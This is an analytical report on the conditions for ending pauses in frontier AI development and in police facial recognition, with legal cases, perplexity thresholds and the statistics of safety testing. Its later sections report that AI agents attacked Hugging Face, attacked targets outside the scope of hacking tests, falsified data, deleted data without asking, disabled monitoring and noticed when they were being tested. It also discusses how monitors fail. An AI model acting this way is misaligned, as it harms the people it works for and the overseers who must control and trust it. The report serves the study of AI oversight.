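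On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident caused the delay and that smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

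OpenAI had some idea of what finishing would look like because it had a specific failure to repair, but Anthropic has no such reference point. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These figures show effort, but not how much would be enough for the company to end its pause, which only Anthropic decides.

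*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, raises the more basic objection that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading, already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". Lying in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but the disclosure does not help anyone check whether the work justified ending it. The prospectus also distanced the company from its chief executive's wider campaign. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it warned that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

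Anthropic has also adopted a short fixed delay. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable, though safety and security work may continue. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. These delays have no exit condition, so they would end on schedule even if the developer learned something alarming during the wait.

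### Checkpoints instead of a halt

Amodei (2026) doesn't describe any of this as a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, values its benefits, and believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This condition for starting a halt is no more exact than the conditions for ending one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei never explains how he would find out that he was wrong.

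His alternative, set out in the September essay, was for development to continue through a series of checks. Companies would take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models", and third-party evaluators would confirm that they had. Two developments had changed his mind about the speed of development. AI systems had begun to contribute heavily to building their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet.

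Under a checkpoint, unlike a moratorium, each company waits only until it passes. One might clear it in a month and another in a year, and nobody would have to settle whether AI in general had become safe. Amodei partly specifies who would judge, since outside evaluators would be embedded in each company. But he describes their job as verifying, reporting and helping to assess, and doesn't give them the power to hold a model back. He also doesn't say how to measure "adequate" time. His later proposals for legislation would add a regulator that could block the release of a dangerous model.

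### OpenAI's moving limits

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's proposal. Its two principles are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

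The second principle resembles the Seoul commitments, except that all developers would share the same thresholds. OpenAI complains that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards. It gives the September pause as an example, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". Under shared thresholds, a cautious company would no longer fall behind by waiting.

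The first principle has no counterpart in the other calls. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Solving alignment would therefore not be enough to remove the limit. The limit could rise as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grows and as people become more capable, but OpenAI does not describe a point at which it would disappear. This makes it closer to a permanent, adjustable limit than to a temporary moratorium.

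OpenAI gives no figure for any threshold and does not say who would decide whether safeguards are sufficient. It concedes that interpreting the standards will take "some degree of judgment", and it leaves "society" to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Like public buy-in, that last condition is political and has no procedure for determining when it is met.

### Perplexity as the yardstick

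OpenAI favours using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set the thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure in his 22 November essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. Such a model works through a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A tester looks up the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. If those probabilities over n tokens are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

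log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct tokens in a three-token text. Its log-perplexity is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, so on average it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures this on a fixed snapshot of its internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the log-perplexity figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to resolve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that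 the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki argues that entirely new abilities appeared along the way, even though the steps look small. He expects more new abilities at log-perplexities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Pachocki does not know what those abilities will be, and he acknowledges that the earlier ones were not obvious in advance either. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a precaution, not the point at which a model gains a particular dangerous ability, because nobody knows which abilities arrive at which score. Pachocki has not proposed 0.70 or any other limit, and Exame points out that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation. The choice would matter a great deal, because a first limit of 0.75 might already bind OpenAI, while one of 0.65 would let developers pass through the whole range in which he expects surprises.

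Perplexity has one clear advantage over the FLOP limits in the draft treaty. If a company finds a better algorithm, it can train a more capable model with the same amount of computation. The model's perplexity score would probably improve, but a FLOP limit would not register the change. The disadvantage is that inspectors can't measure perplexity until a training run is under way, whereas they can estimate the computation beforehand.

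Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses, according to Mint's *Explained*. Developers use different training and test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Text is never fully predictable, so perplexity has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger leaps in ability, so evenly spaced thresholds would become increasingly permissive.

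His most damaging remaining objection seems to be that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, greatly increases what the model can do without lowering its perplexity. As thezvi observes, OpenAI's published graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, because nearly all the progress in between came from reasoning and from training after the pretraining stage. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed all of that progress. This is presumably why OpenAI and Pachocki both want other measurements as well, but they have not specified which ones.

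The problem of comparing models looks easier to solve. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation data and obtained 0.819. The two companies divide text into tokens in the same way, so their scores are comparable. For companies that do it differently, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte, which measures prediction against the length of the raw text and so doesn't depend on the choice of tokens. However, Microsoft committed only to sharing its scores and did not commit to stopping at any particular score.

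### Monitorability as the first criterion

Pachocki would have developers hold models at the first limit "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone", and he wants the industry to agree on that milestone in advance. OpenAI adopted the same priority on 30 November, explaining that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

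Monitorability is how well a developer can follow what a model is doing and why. Developers rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of unwanted behaviour. Pachocki's one example of a milestone is a successor to these monitors. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects current methods of auditing alignment to become less effective and models to become more aware of when they are being tested. He also thinks AI-driven research could produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that AI will speed up work on monitoring enough to keep pace.

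Putting monitorability first makes sense, because developers who cannot follow what a model is doing have little basis for any other judgement about its safety. But it is a modest criterion, since a developer might monitor a badly aligned model very well and learn only that it was badly aligned. The milestone is also vague, despite the word "concrete", because Pachocki gives no detection rate that a successor to today's monitors would have to reach. A monitor that works at one level of ability might also fail at the next, so developers would have to meet the criterion again at each new limit.

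Pachocki's earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (6 September), supported voluntary slowdowns until the laboratories had common safety standards. Companies could meet that coordination condition by signing an agreement, without making any model safer. The November proposal is more demanding because its standards would set requirements for the models themselves. No such agreement or rule was in force when he published the proposal, so development continues by default for now.

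The table breaks each call and each company pause into its parts. In the last column, "halt" means work stays stopped while the answer is in doubt.

| Call or pause | Criterion | Evidence | Judge | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Shared protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", after at least six months | Outside audits; no number | None named | Halt for six months, then unclear |
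| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Severe risks below the company's own thresholds | Company assessments; no common number | Each company | Halt, for a model whose risks the company cannot reduce |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Scientific consensus on safety and control; public buy-in (political) | Not specified; no number | None named | Halt |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Possible conditions: alignment track record, consensus on methods, misuse controls, a monitored global project | "Years-long" record; no exact number | The United States and China, by consensus (political) | Halt |
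| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Repairs to containment and monitoring | Attacks by its own AI agents; no published pass mark | OpenAI | Halt; ended 1 October |
| Pacing proposal by Amodei, September 2026 | Adequate time to align and safeguard models | Confirmation by outside evaluators; no number | Evaluators, without a stated veto | Development continues at a slower pace |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Satisfactory progress on security | Not specified; no number | Anthropic | Halt on pretraining the next flagship model |
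| Pachocki's essay, 22 November 2026 | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Perplexity and other measures for the limit; no number for the limit or the milestone | None named | Halt at the limit, once developers agree on one |
| OpenAI's proposal, 30 November 2026 | Sufficient safeguards at each threshold, monitorability first; how far to go is for society (political) | Perplexity and other evaluations; no number | None named | Halt at each threshold, once shared standards exist |

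## How can compliance with the legal conditions be checked?

If a government says it has met the UN's conditions for ending a moratorium on live facial recognition, anyone can check part of that claim using public documents. They can read the data protection statute and the law that sets up an oversight body, and see whether the authorities have published who supplied their software and how accurate it is.

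Finding out whether an oversight body works takes longer. A checker would look at what the body can order the police to do, how many staff it has, which cases it has decided and whether the police obeyed. Britain had two relevant regulators when its courts first considered police use of live facial recognition. The Court of Appeal noted in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) that the Surveillance Camera Commissioner could encourage the police to follow a code of practice but could not enforce it. The Information Commissioner, who ran the data protection authority (the ICO), had enforcement powers.

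Even a regulator with strong powers may take years to get a result. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells searches of a large database of faces. According to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026), Clearview was still contesting the fine in October 2026. It argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete its data could end its business. A count of the ICO's fines would include this one, although it is not yet final.

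The ICO has also reviewed how British police use facial recognition. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the ICO found forces need to improve their oversight by checking for accuracy and bias and making sure they are allowed to use the photographs they search. Merseyside Police have held back from using the technology because of concerns about some 300,000 mugshots. The review is evidence that the regulator examines what the police do, but it also found basic problems years after the first deployments.

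Necessity and proportionality are the hardest conditions to check because they call for a judgement. An auditor can confirm that the police considered other methods, recorded their reasons and estimated the harm, but someone must still judge whether the use is necessary and proportionate. Checklists can help with the auditor's part. For example, the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) points to a structured framework for assessing how far automated analysis intrudes on privacy. The framework covers human inspection and data management as well as the algorithm.

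### The South Wales case

South Wales Police led the national trials of live facial recognition with a system called AFR Locate. Its watchlists usually held 400 to 800 people. The force used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces, the overwhelming majority belonging to people of no interest to the police.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said police facial recognition cameras had captured him twice in Cardiff, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. The police could not check this, but they accepted his account for pragmatic reasons, and the case went ahead. If they had disputed it, he might have struggled to show that the system had affected him.

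The High Court rejected Bridges's claim in 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds, which concerned the legal framework, the data protection impact assessment and the duty to consider equality. He lost on proportionality and on whether the force had an adequate policy document for handling sensitive data.

To assess the legal framework, the judges searched the data protection statute, the national camera code and the force's own policies for rules on who could go on a watchlist and where the police could use the cameras. One police document listed suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges said this last category could cover anyone of interest to the police. A second document omitted it. The force's lawyer could cite little more on location than a statement that the police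 had tried the system at all types of event, from concerts to indoor arenas. This statement did not limit where they could use it in future. The judges concluded that individual officers had too much discretion and that the force's use of the system was not "in accordance with the law".

The court did not ask Parliament for a new statute, so a checker who insisted on a special facial recognition statute would have required more than the court did. A local police policy can count as law for this purpose if the force publishes it and it limits officers' discretion. Someone who checked only whether Britain had a data protection statute would therefore have wrongly passed the force. However, a police policy is a weaker guarantee than the "strict privacy and data protection laws" in the UN conditions, because the police can rewrite it themselves.

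The judges found that the use had no adequate legal basis, so they did not need to decide whether it was proportionate, but they did so anyway. The British test resembles the UN's, and its last step is to decide whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. Bridges's lawyers contested only that balance on appeal, so the judges never tested whether the police could have found the people they wanted in a less intrusive way.

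His lawyers wanted the court to weigh the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges mainly considered the effect on Bridges, because that was what his claim was about. The software had processed his face almost instantly and then discarded the data, and no officer had spoken to him. The judges thought the effect on each of the other passers-by was equally negligible, and that adding these effects together was not "a question of simple multiplication". But they accepted that in a challenge to a general policy, it might be right to weigh the effect on everybody.

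The legality and proportionality grounds came out differently because legality, which the judges called "a binary question", depended on the wording of documents that governed every deployment, whereas proportionality depended on what had happened to one man on two days. On proportionality, the judges were also reviewing the High Court's assessment, which they would overturn only if it was wrong. They declined to consider what would follow if the police connected the software to the whole national camera network, so their ruling settles very little about whether a national system would be proportionate.

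Bridges won on the impact assessment because he had won on legality. The force had assumed in its assessment that it was not infringing anyone's right to privacy, so it had not dealt with the risks created by its officers' wide discretion. The complaint about the policy document failed mainly because both deployments took place before the 2018 statute that required one, and because the force had since revised the document in line with new ICO guidance.

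The equality ground is the most useful for checking the UN condition on discrimination. British public bodies must consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes. The police force lost on this ground because it had never taken adequate steps to find out whether the software was biased. Bridges's lawyers did not claim that it was, and the court made no finding that it was.

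A police officer reviewed 290 facial recognition alerts, 208 of them false, and saw no sign of bias. He classed 98.5% of the people in the false alerts as white north European. But he could not calculate an error rate for any group, because he didn't know the race or sex of the people who had walked past without setting off an alert. The system deleted those people's data almost immediately, so nobody could find out. The judges regarded this deletion as a crucial safeguard for privacy, but it also destroys the evidence needed to look for discrimination in the street. A police force that wants to protect privacy and check for bias has to run a separate test on people whose characteristics it knows.

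The manufacturer would not release details of the faces it had used to train the software, because they were commercially sensitive. The judges thought this might be understandable but said it did not excuse the police from their own duty to investigate. They also said it was not enough for an officer to review every match before anyone acted on it, since people also make mistakes in identifying strangers.

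The court granted a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, which both sides agreed was the only remedy needed. It did not order the force to stop, and the judges said it was not their job to design policies that would comply. A court can therefore rule that a government has failed a condition without specifying exactly what would meet it.

South Wales Police later resumed using live facial recognition, and some changes in police practice closely match the judgment. Brian Sims, writing in *Security Matters*, describes watchlists of people whom the police suspect of involvement in crime and expect to find where the cameras are running. This links the choice of people to the choice of location, as the judges had suggested. The force also joined London's Metropolitan Police in commissioning an independent test of the software for bias.

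### The man with the cardboard figure

The European Court of Human Rights addressed the question of necessity more directly in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained protester. The police found images of him on Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro several days later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration.

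He could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law didn't require them to record its use or tell him about it. The Strasbourg judges inferred that the police had used it, partly because there was no other explanation for how they had identified him so quickly and partly because the government did not expressly deny it. If the judges had insisted on direct proof, the absence of records would have protected the police.

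The judges strongly doubted that Russian law contained adequate limits, but they based their decision on necessity. Glukhin had protested peacefully and endangered nobody, so there was no pressing social need to use such an intrusive technology to find and arrest him. They found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

The case suggests that a court can judge necessity with confidence when the facts are extreme. It is less helpful for a station where police are looking for people wanted for violent crimes, because the aim is serious and the harm to most passengers is slight. The ruling also had little practical force in Russia, which had stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights the year before.

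### The challenge to London's police

In February 2024, live facial recognition near London Bridge misidentified Shaun Thompson, a community worker, as his brother, who was on a police watchlist. Officers stopped him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in court. By then the force was using the technology routinely. Big Brother Watch's *High Court to Hear Landmark Legal Challenge Against Police Live Facial Recognition* reports 9 deployments between 2020 and 2022 and 231 in 2025, when the cameras scanned 4.2 million faces.

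The police changed their policy before the case came to a hearing. According to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over*, the force accepted that parts of the old policy were not "clearly expressed". In September 2024 it adopted a new version that removed broad watchlist categories such as victims and associates of other people on the list. The force also paid Thompson a settlement. He got a remedy, but he knew about the mistake because officers had stopped him, and a campaign group supported him.

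In April 2026 two judges dismissed the challenge to the new policy. According to the summary of the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the police may use the cameras in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, for protective security at places such as major events, and where specific intelligence indicates a wanted person is likely to be present. The policy also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise deployments. The judges found that these rules dealt with the failings identified in *Bridges* and left no room for arbitrary decisions.

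Sir Mark Rowley, who heads the Metropolitan Police, said the court had been clear that the force's use of live facial recognition was "lawful and supported by strong safeguards", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. The ruling was narrower than that, because the claimants had argued only that the policy was too vague to count as law. They did not challenge its proportionality or bring a claim under the equality duty. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, a law firm's note on the case, adds that the court left the repeated use of watchlists undecided because the claimants had not properly pleaded the point. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also concludes that the case's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

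The judges also refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covers and how well the technology works. The claimants said their evidence showed that most of the city's public spaces fell within the definition of a crime hotspot. The High Court of Justice held that such evidence did not help it decide whether the policy was lawful. That view is defensible, because in judicial review a court decides only whether a public body has acted within its powers. But anyone deciding whether to end a moratorium would want to know how much the policy covers and how well the technology works.

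The judges relied in part on a safeguard that requires officers to assess proportionality before every deployment, including the risk of discouraging lawful protest. The policy therefore passed the test of legality partly because the police check proportionality themselves, and nobody in the case examined how well they do it. Thompson has decided to appeal, with the support of Big Brother Watch.

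### The proposed British law

The government proposes to replace what it calls a "vast patchwork system" of oversight. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog. The law would require deployments to be "intelligence-led and proportionate", and police would have to produce independent test results showing that their software does not discriminate by age, sex or race. According to Biometric Update, the watchdog would be able to pause deployments. That power would largely fill the gap on reimposition in the UN calls, because the watchdog could stop the cameras again without waiting for a court case or a new law.

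The watchdog does not exist yet, so nobody can check whether it works. In mid-November the government had not put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked how necessity and proportionality would be measured, who would decide whether a use was effective and acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough resources. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* reports that he also wants to know which safeguards Parliament will write into the statute and which the government will leave to a code of practice.

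The answer to this last question could decide how useful the law is. Big Brother Watch says that codes of practice offer "little legal accountability if breached". It points out that the government is rolling out five times as many live facial recognition cameras while the safeguards are still being designed, and wants the expansion halted until they are in place. Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026) reports that the Scottish government, by contrast, intends to make sure that police use is lawful before deployments start. Anyone checking the rules there would not also have to persuade a police force to give up a tool it already uses.

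### Testing the software

After *Bridges*, the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested NEC's NeoFace software (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). In 2022, about 400 volunteers of known age, sex and ethnicity walked past police cameras running the software. Because the testers knew who had passed the cameras, they could calculate the error rates that the police officer in South Wales could not.

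At a match threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers who were on the watchlist. It raised a false alert for about one person in 6,000 when the watchlist had 10,000 faces, and about one in 60,000 when it had 1,000, because a passer-by had fewer people to resemble. The differences between ethnic groups and between the sexes were not statistically significant at that threshold, but at lower thresholds the software wrongly matched Black volunteers more often than others.

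The police and their critics interpreted these results differently. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* emphasises that at some settings the groups do not differ significantly. Big Brother Watch (2023) replied that the report confirmed significant race and sex biases, which the police could mitigate by changing the settings. Both descriptions can be true because the bias depends on the threshold. An auditor therefore needs to know both how the software performed in the test and which threshold the police used on the day.

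A test can also find no significant difference between groups when a real one exists. Suppose the software raises false alerts for one in 6,000 people in the first group and three in 6,000 in the second. Testers who scan 6,000 people from each group should expect one false alert in the first and three in the second, but they could easily get those numbers by chance even if the software treated the groups equally. The rarer false alerts are, the more people a laboratory has to scan before it can rule out a difference between groups.

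The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports that in 2026 the laboratory tested a second live system, Apollo 4, using the same method and the data collected in 2022. Using the same data allows a fair comparison between products, but it does not show how either performs with the cameras, lighting and watchlists that a force uses now.

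### Seventeen false alerts

Take an illustrative example with rates close to those in the 2023 test. The police scan 100,000 passers-by, 10 of whom are on the watchlist. The software recognises 90% of wanted people and raises a false alert for one in every 6,000 others:

true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts = 99,990 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 17

The system wrongly flags fewer than two people in every 10,000, yet about two-thirds of its 26 alerts are wrong. Because so few of the people who pass are on the watchlist, even a very low error rate produces more false alerts than there are wanted people to find. If only one wanted person came past, the police could expect equally accurate software to produce about 17 false alerts and at most one correct one.

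The result also depends heavily on the false-alert rate. Under South Wales Police's procedure, quoted in *Bridges*, the rate should not exceed one in 1,000. Biometric Update reports that the Metropolitan Police counted only 12 false alerts among more than three million faces scanned in a year, or roughly one in 250,000. The table applies each rate to the same crowd and keeps the number of true alerts at nine, although police would probably find fewer wanted people with a stricter threshold.

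| False-alert rate | Where the rate comes from | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | South Wales Police's own upper limit | 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 6,000 | 2023 test, watchlist of 10,000 | 17 | 35% |
| 1 in 60,000 | 2023 test, watchlist of 1,000 | 2 | 84% |
| 1 in 250,000 | Metropolitan Police's count in the field | 0.4 | 96% |

The London figure is encouraging, but it comes from the police and includes only the false alerts they recognised as false. It also doesn't show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, because they can be counted only in a controlled test.

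Paragraph 59(d) of the UN report requires "no significant accuracy issues". Whether 17 false alerts would break that condition depends partly on how well officers catch the mistakes. They can fail to, as they did with Thompson, who said that even his bank cards and passport did not convince the police. Seventeen stops like his in one day would be hard to call insignificant. But a city looking for nine people wanted for murder might accept a few brief and polite conversations with the wrong person.

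The laboratory can measure the error rate, but it has no authority to decide how much error is acceptable. In *Bridges* the judges required the police to investigate bias without setting a maximum error rate, and in 2026 the High Court would not hear expert evidence on effectiveness. A legislature could set a limit, as Virginia's did when it wrote a minimum accuracy into its statute, and so could the proposed British watchdog if Parliament gives it that power. A useful limit would have to specify the match threshold, the size of the watchlist and the action that officers may take after an alert, because the same software could otherwise pass at one location and fail at another.

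## How can a claim that a frontier system is safe be checked?

The National Physical Laboratory needed only about 400 volunteers to test facial recognition, because the software has one task and the testers knew the right answer each time someone walked past the camera. A frontier model writes code, answers medical questions and operates other software, and nobody has a complete list of what people will ask it to do. Its safety would therefore be hard to check even if neither the developer nor the model tried to mislead the testers.

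### How much a clean record proves

Suppose testers give a model n tasks and it does nothing dangerous on any of them. If the tasks are independent and the model has the same probability p of failing on each, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper bound on p, the testers look for the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

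n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A model that completes 3,000 tasks without a failure therefore has an upper bound of 1 in 1,000. It may be far safer, but 3,000 tasks are too few to show it. A bound of 1 in a million requires about 3 million tasks without a failure, and a single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

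Even a dangerous failure rate of one in a million may be too high. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous abilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose a model is given a billion tasks a year and fails dangerously on one in a million. That is a thousand dangerous failures a year, and if one in a hundred of them led to severe harm, there would be ten disasters a year.

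If each test took an hour, 10,000 copies of the model could run 3 million tests in less than two weeks. Checking the results for failures is harder, and with that many records the checker will usually be another AI model. If the checker detects only half the failures, n tests with no detected failures show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 6/n, rather than 3/n.

This arithmetic applies to results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation. A monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning that the action was part of a broader misaligned plan. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, checked whether Astra would falsify data in a simulated research task. The UK's AI Security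 Institute (UK AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident, and counted its attacks on targets outside the exercise.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Failures | Trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity-4 flags in simulated coding tasks | 0 | 54,218 | 1 in 18,000 |
| False data labels, when the prompt explained the harm they would do (Apollo) | 0 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
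| Out-of-scope attacks, when the instructions ruled out the internet (UK AISI) | 2 | 500 | 1 in 80 |
| Out-of-scope attacks, when the instructions did not mention the internet (UK AISI) | 60 | 499 | 1 in 7 |

Even the lowest of these bounds would allow 55 severity-4 failures a day in a service that handled a million tasks daily. The bound holds only if the trials were independent and resembled real use.

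### Why the trials are neither independent nor realistic

Testers often run the same scenario many times. Suppose 3,000 clean trials consist of 100 scenarios with 30 runs each, and the scenario almost always determines how the model behaves. The testers then have closer to 100 independent trials than 3,000, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 100. Apollo's 20,000 clean runs all came from one simulated task, so they give a precise estimate for that task and little information about any other. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs when the prompt did not explain the harm. Apollo did not regard its low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because it had only three days for testing and the model's reasoning often included remarks that it was being tested.

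An average failure rate can hide a failure that always happens in the same circumstances. A model might misbehave only when a task is urgent and somebody has left a password in a file. If one task in 100,000 fits that description, 3,000 random tasks will probably include none, but a company whose staff regularly leave passwords in files would run into the problem every week.

The two UK AISI results show that a small change in conditions can greatly affect a model's behaviour. Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 0.4% when they ruled it out. The rate of misbehaviour depends on how people write instructions, which are often incomplete outside a laboratory, so neither figure is the model's "true" rate.

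A model that passes one test can also fail when another tester looks for the same fault. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test in which a model works on extremely hard hacking problems while an easier but forbidden target is nearby. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did. UK AISI also tested whether Astra would stay within its assigned scope when a hacking problem proved difficult, and it often did not. Astra frequently considered that UK AISI's environment might be simulated, which complicates the comparison because the institute does not yet know how much this influenced the model. OpenAI itself cautions that a rate of zero on its test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world.

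Most tests also run one agent at a time, whereas a swarm of agents carried out the Hugging Face attack. When agents can exchange messages, one agent's bad idea can spread to hundreds of others, so that many fail together. OpenAI has begun to test for this. On problems similar to those in the July incident, 43% of a sample of Sol's runs included speculation about other agents and the chance of contacting them, compared with under 4% for Astra. However, none of the published measurements covers communication among agents working for the same user in the same Codex set-up, which OpenAI has seen internally.

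Simulations are getting more realistic. In the Codex simulation, another model stood in for the software tools Astra was using. OpenAI then showed a judge the simulated ending of each task beside the original and asked which was real. The judge chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. This is a good result, but OpenAI's own engineers had already set these tasks for earlier models, and the company warns that customers use its models differently.

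People may also give a new model new kinds of work, which no collection of past tasks can include. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on a problem for long periods. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. This is a reasonable way to learn when mistakes are small and reversible, but the Statement on Superintelligence is about systems whose first serious mistake might leave no chance to learn from it.

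Evaluations are more reliable for comparing two models than for measuring how safe either one is. In the Codex simulation, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, for actions such as deleting data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Sol received 73 on the same tasks. An unrealistic detail in the simulation would affect both models, so it would distort the comparison less than either individual figure. But an exit condition usually requires an absolute level of safety, which a model may not reach even if it is twice as safe as its predecessor.

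### What a capability evaluation can rule out

A developer could avoid most of these difficulties by showing that its model isn't able to cause a catastrophe, however it behaves. This requires a test of ability that is hard enough that the model doesn't score near the maximum.

METR, one of the groups that reviewed OpenAI's safeguards, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to be "at least 16 hours". Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are that long, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. With so few tasks, a model that solved three of the five could have a true success rate of anywhere from about 15% to 95% on tasks of that length.

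"At least 16 hours" is also a lower bound, while a safety condition needs an upper one. If a treaty halted development at a horizon of 40 hours, testers could not tell from METR's result whether a model was well below the limit or far above it. Longer tasks would fix this, but they are slow and expensive to develop. Testers have to pay skilled people to do each task to learn how long it takes, so a set of month-long tasks would take months to calibrate.

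Even below the ceiling, a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a model that fails the test may still have it. Evaluators call a failure to draw out a model's full ability under-elicitation. It can happen because the model lacks a tool, the prompt is poor or the tester gives up too early. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the policies it compared therefore include evaluations designed to elicit a model's full capabilities. But testers cannot know that they have succeeded, because somebody else might find a better method after release.

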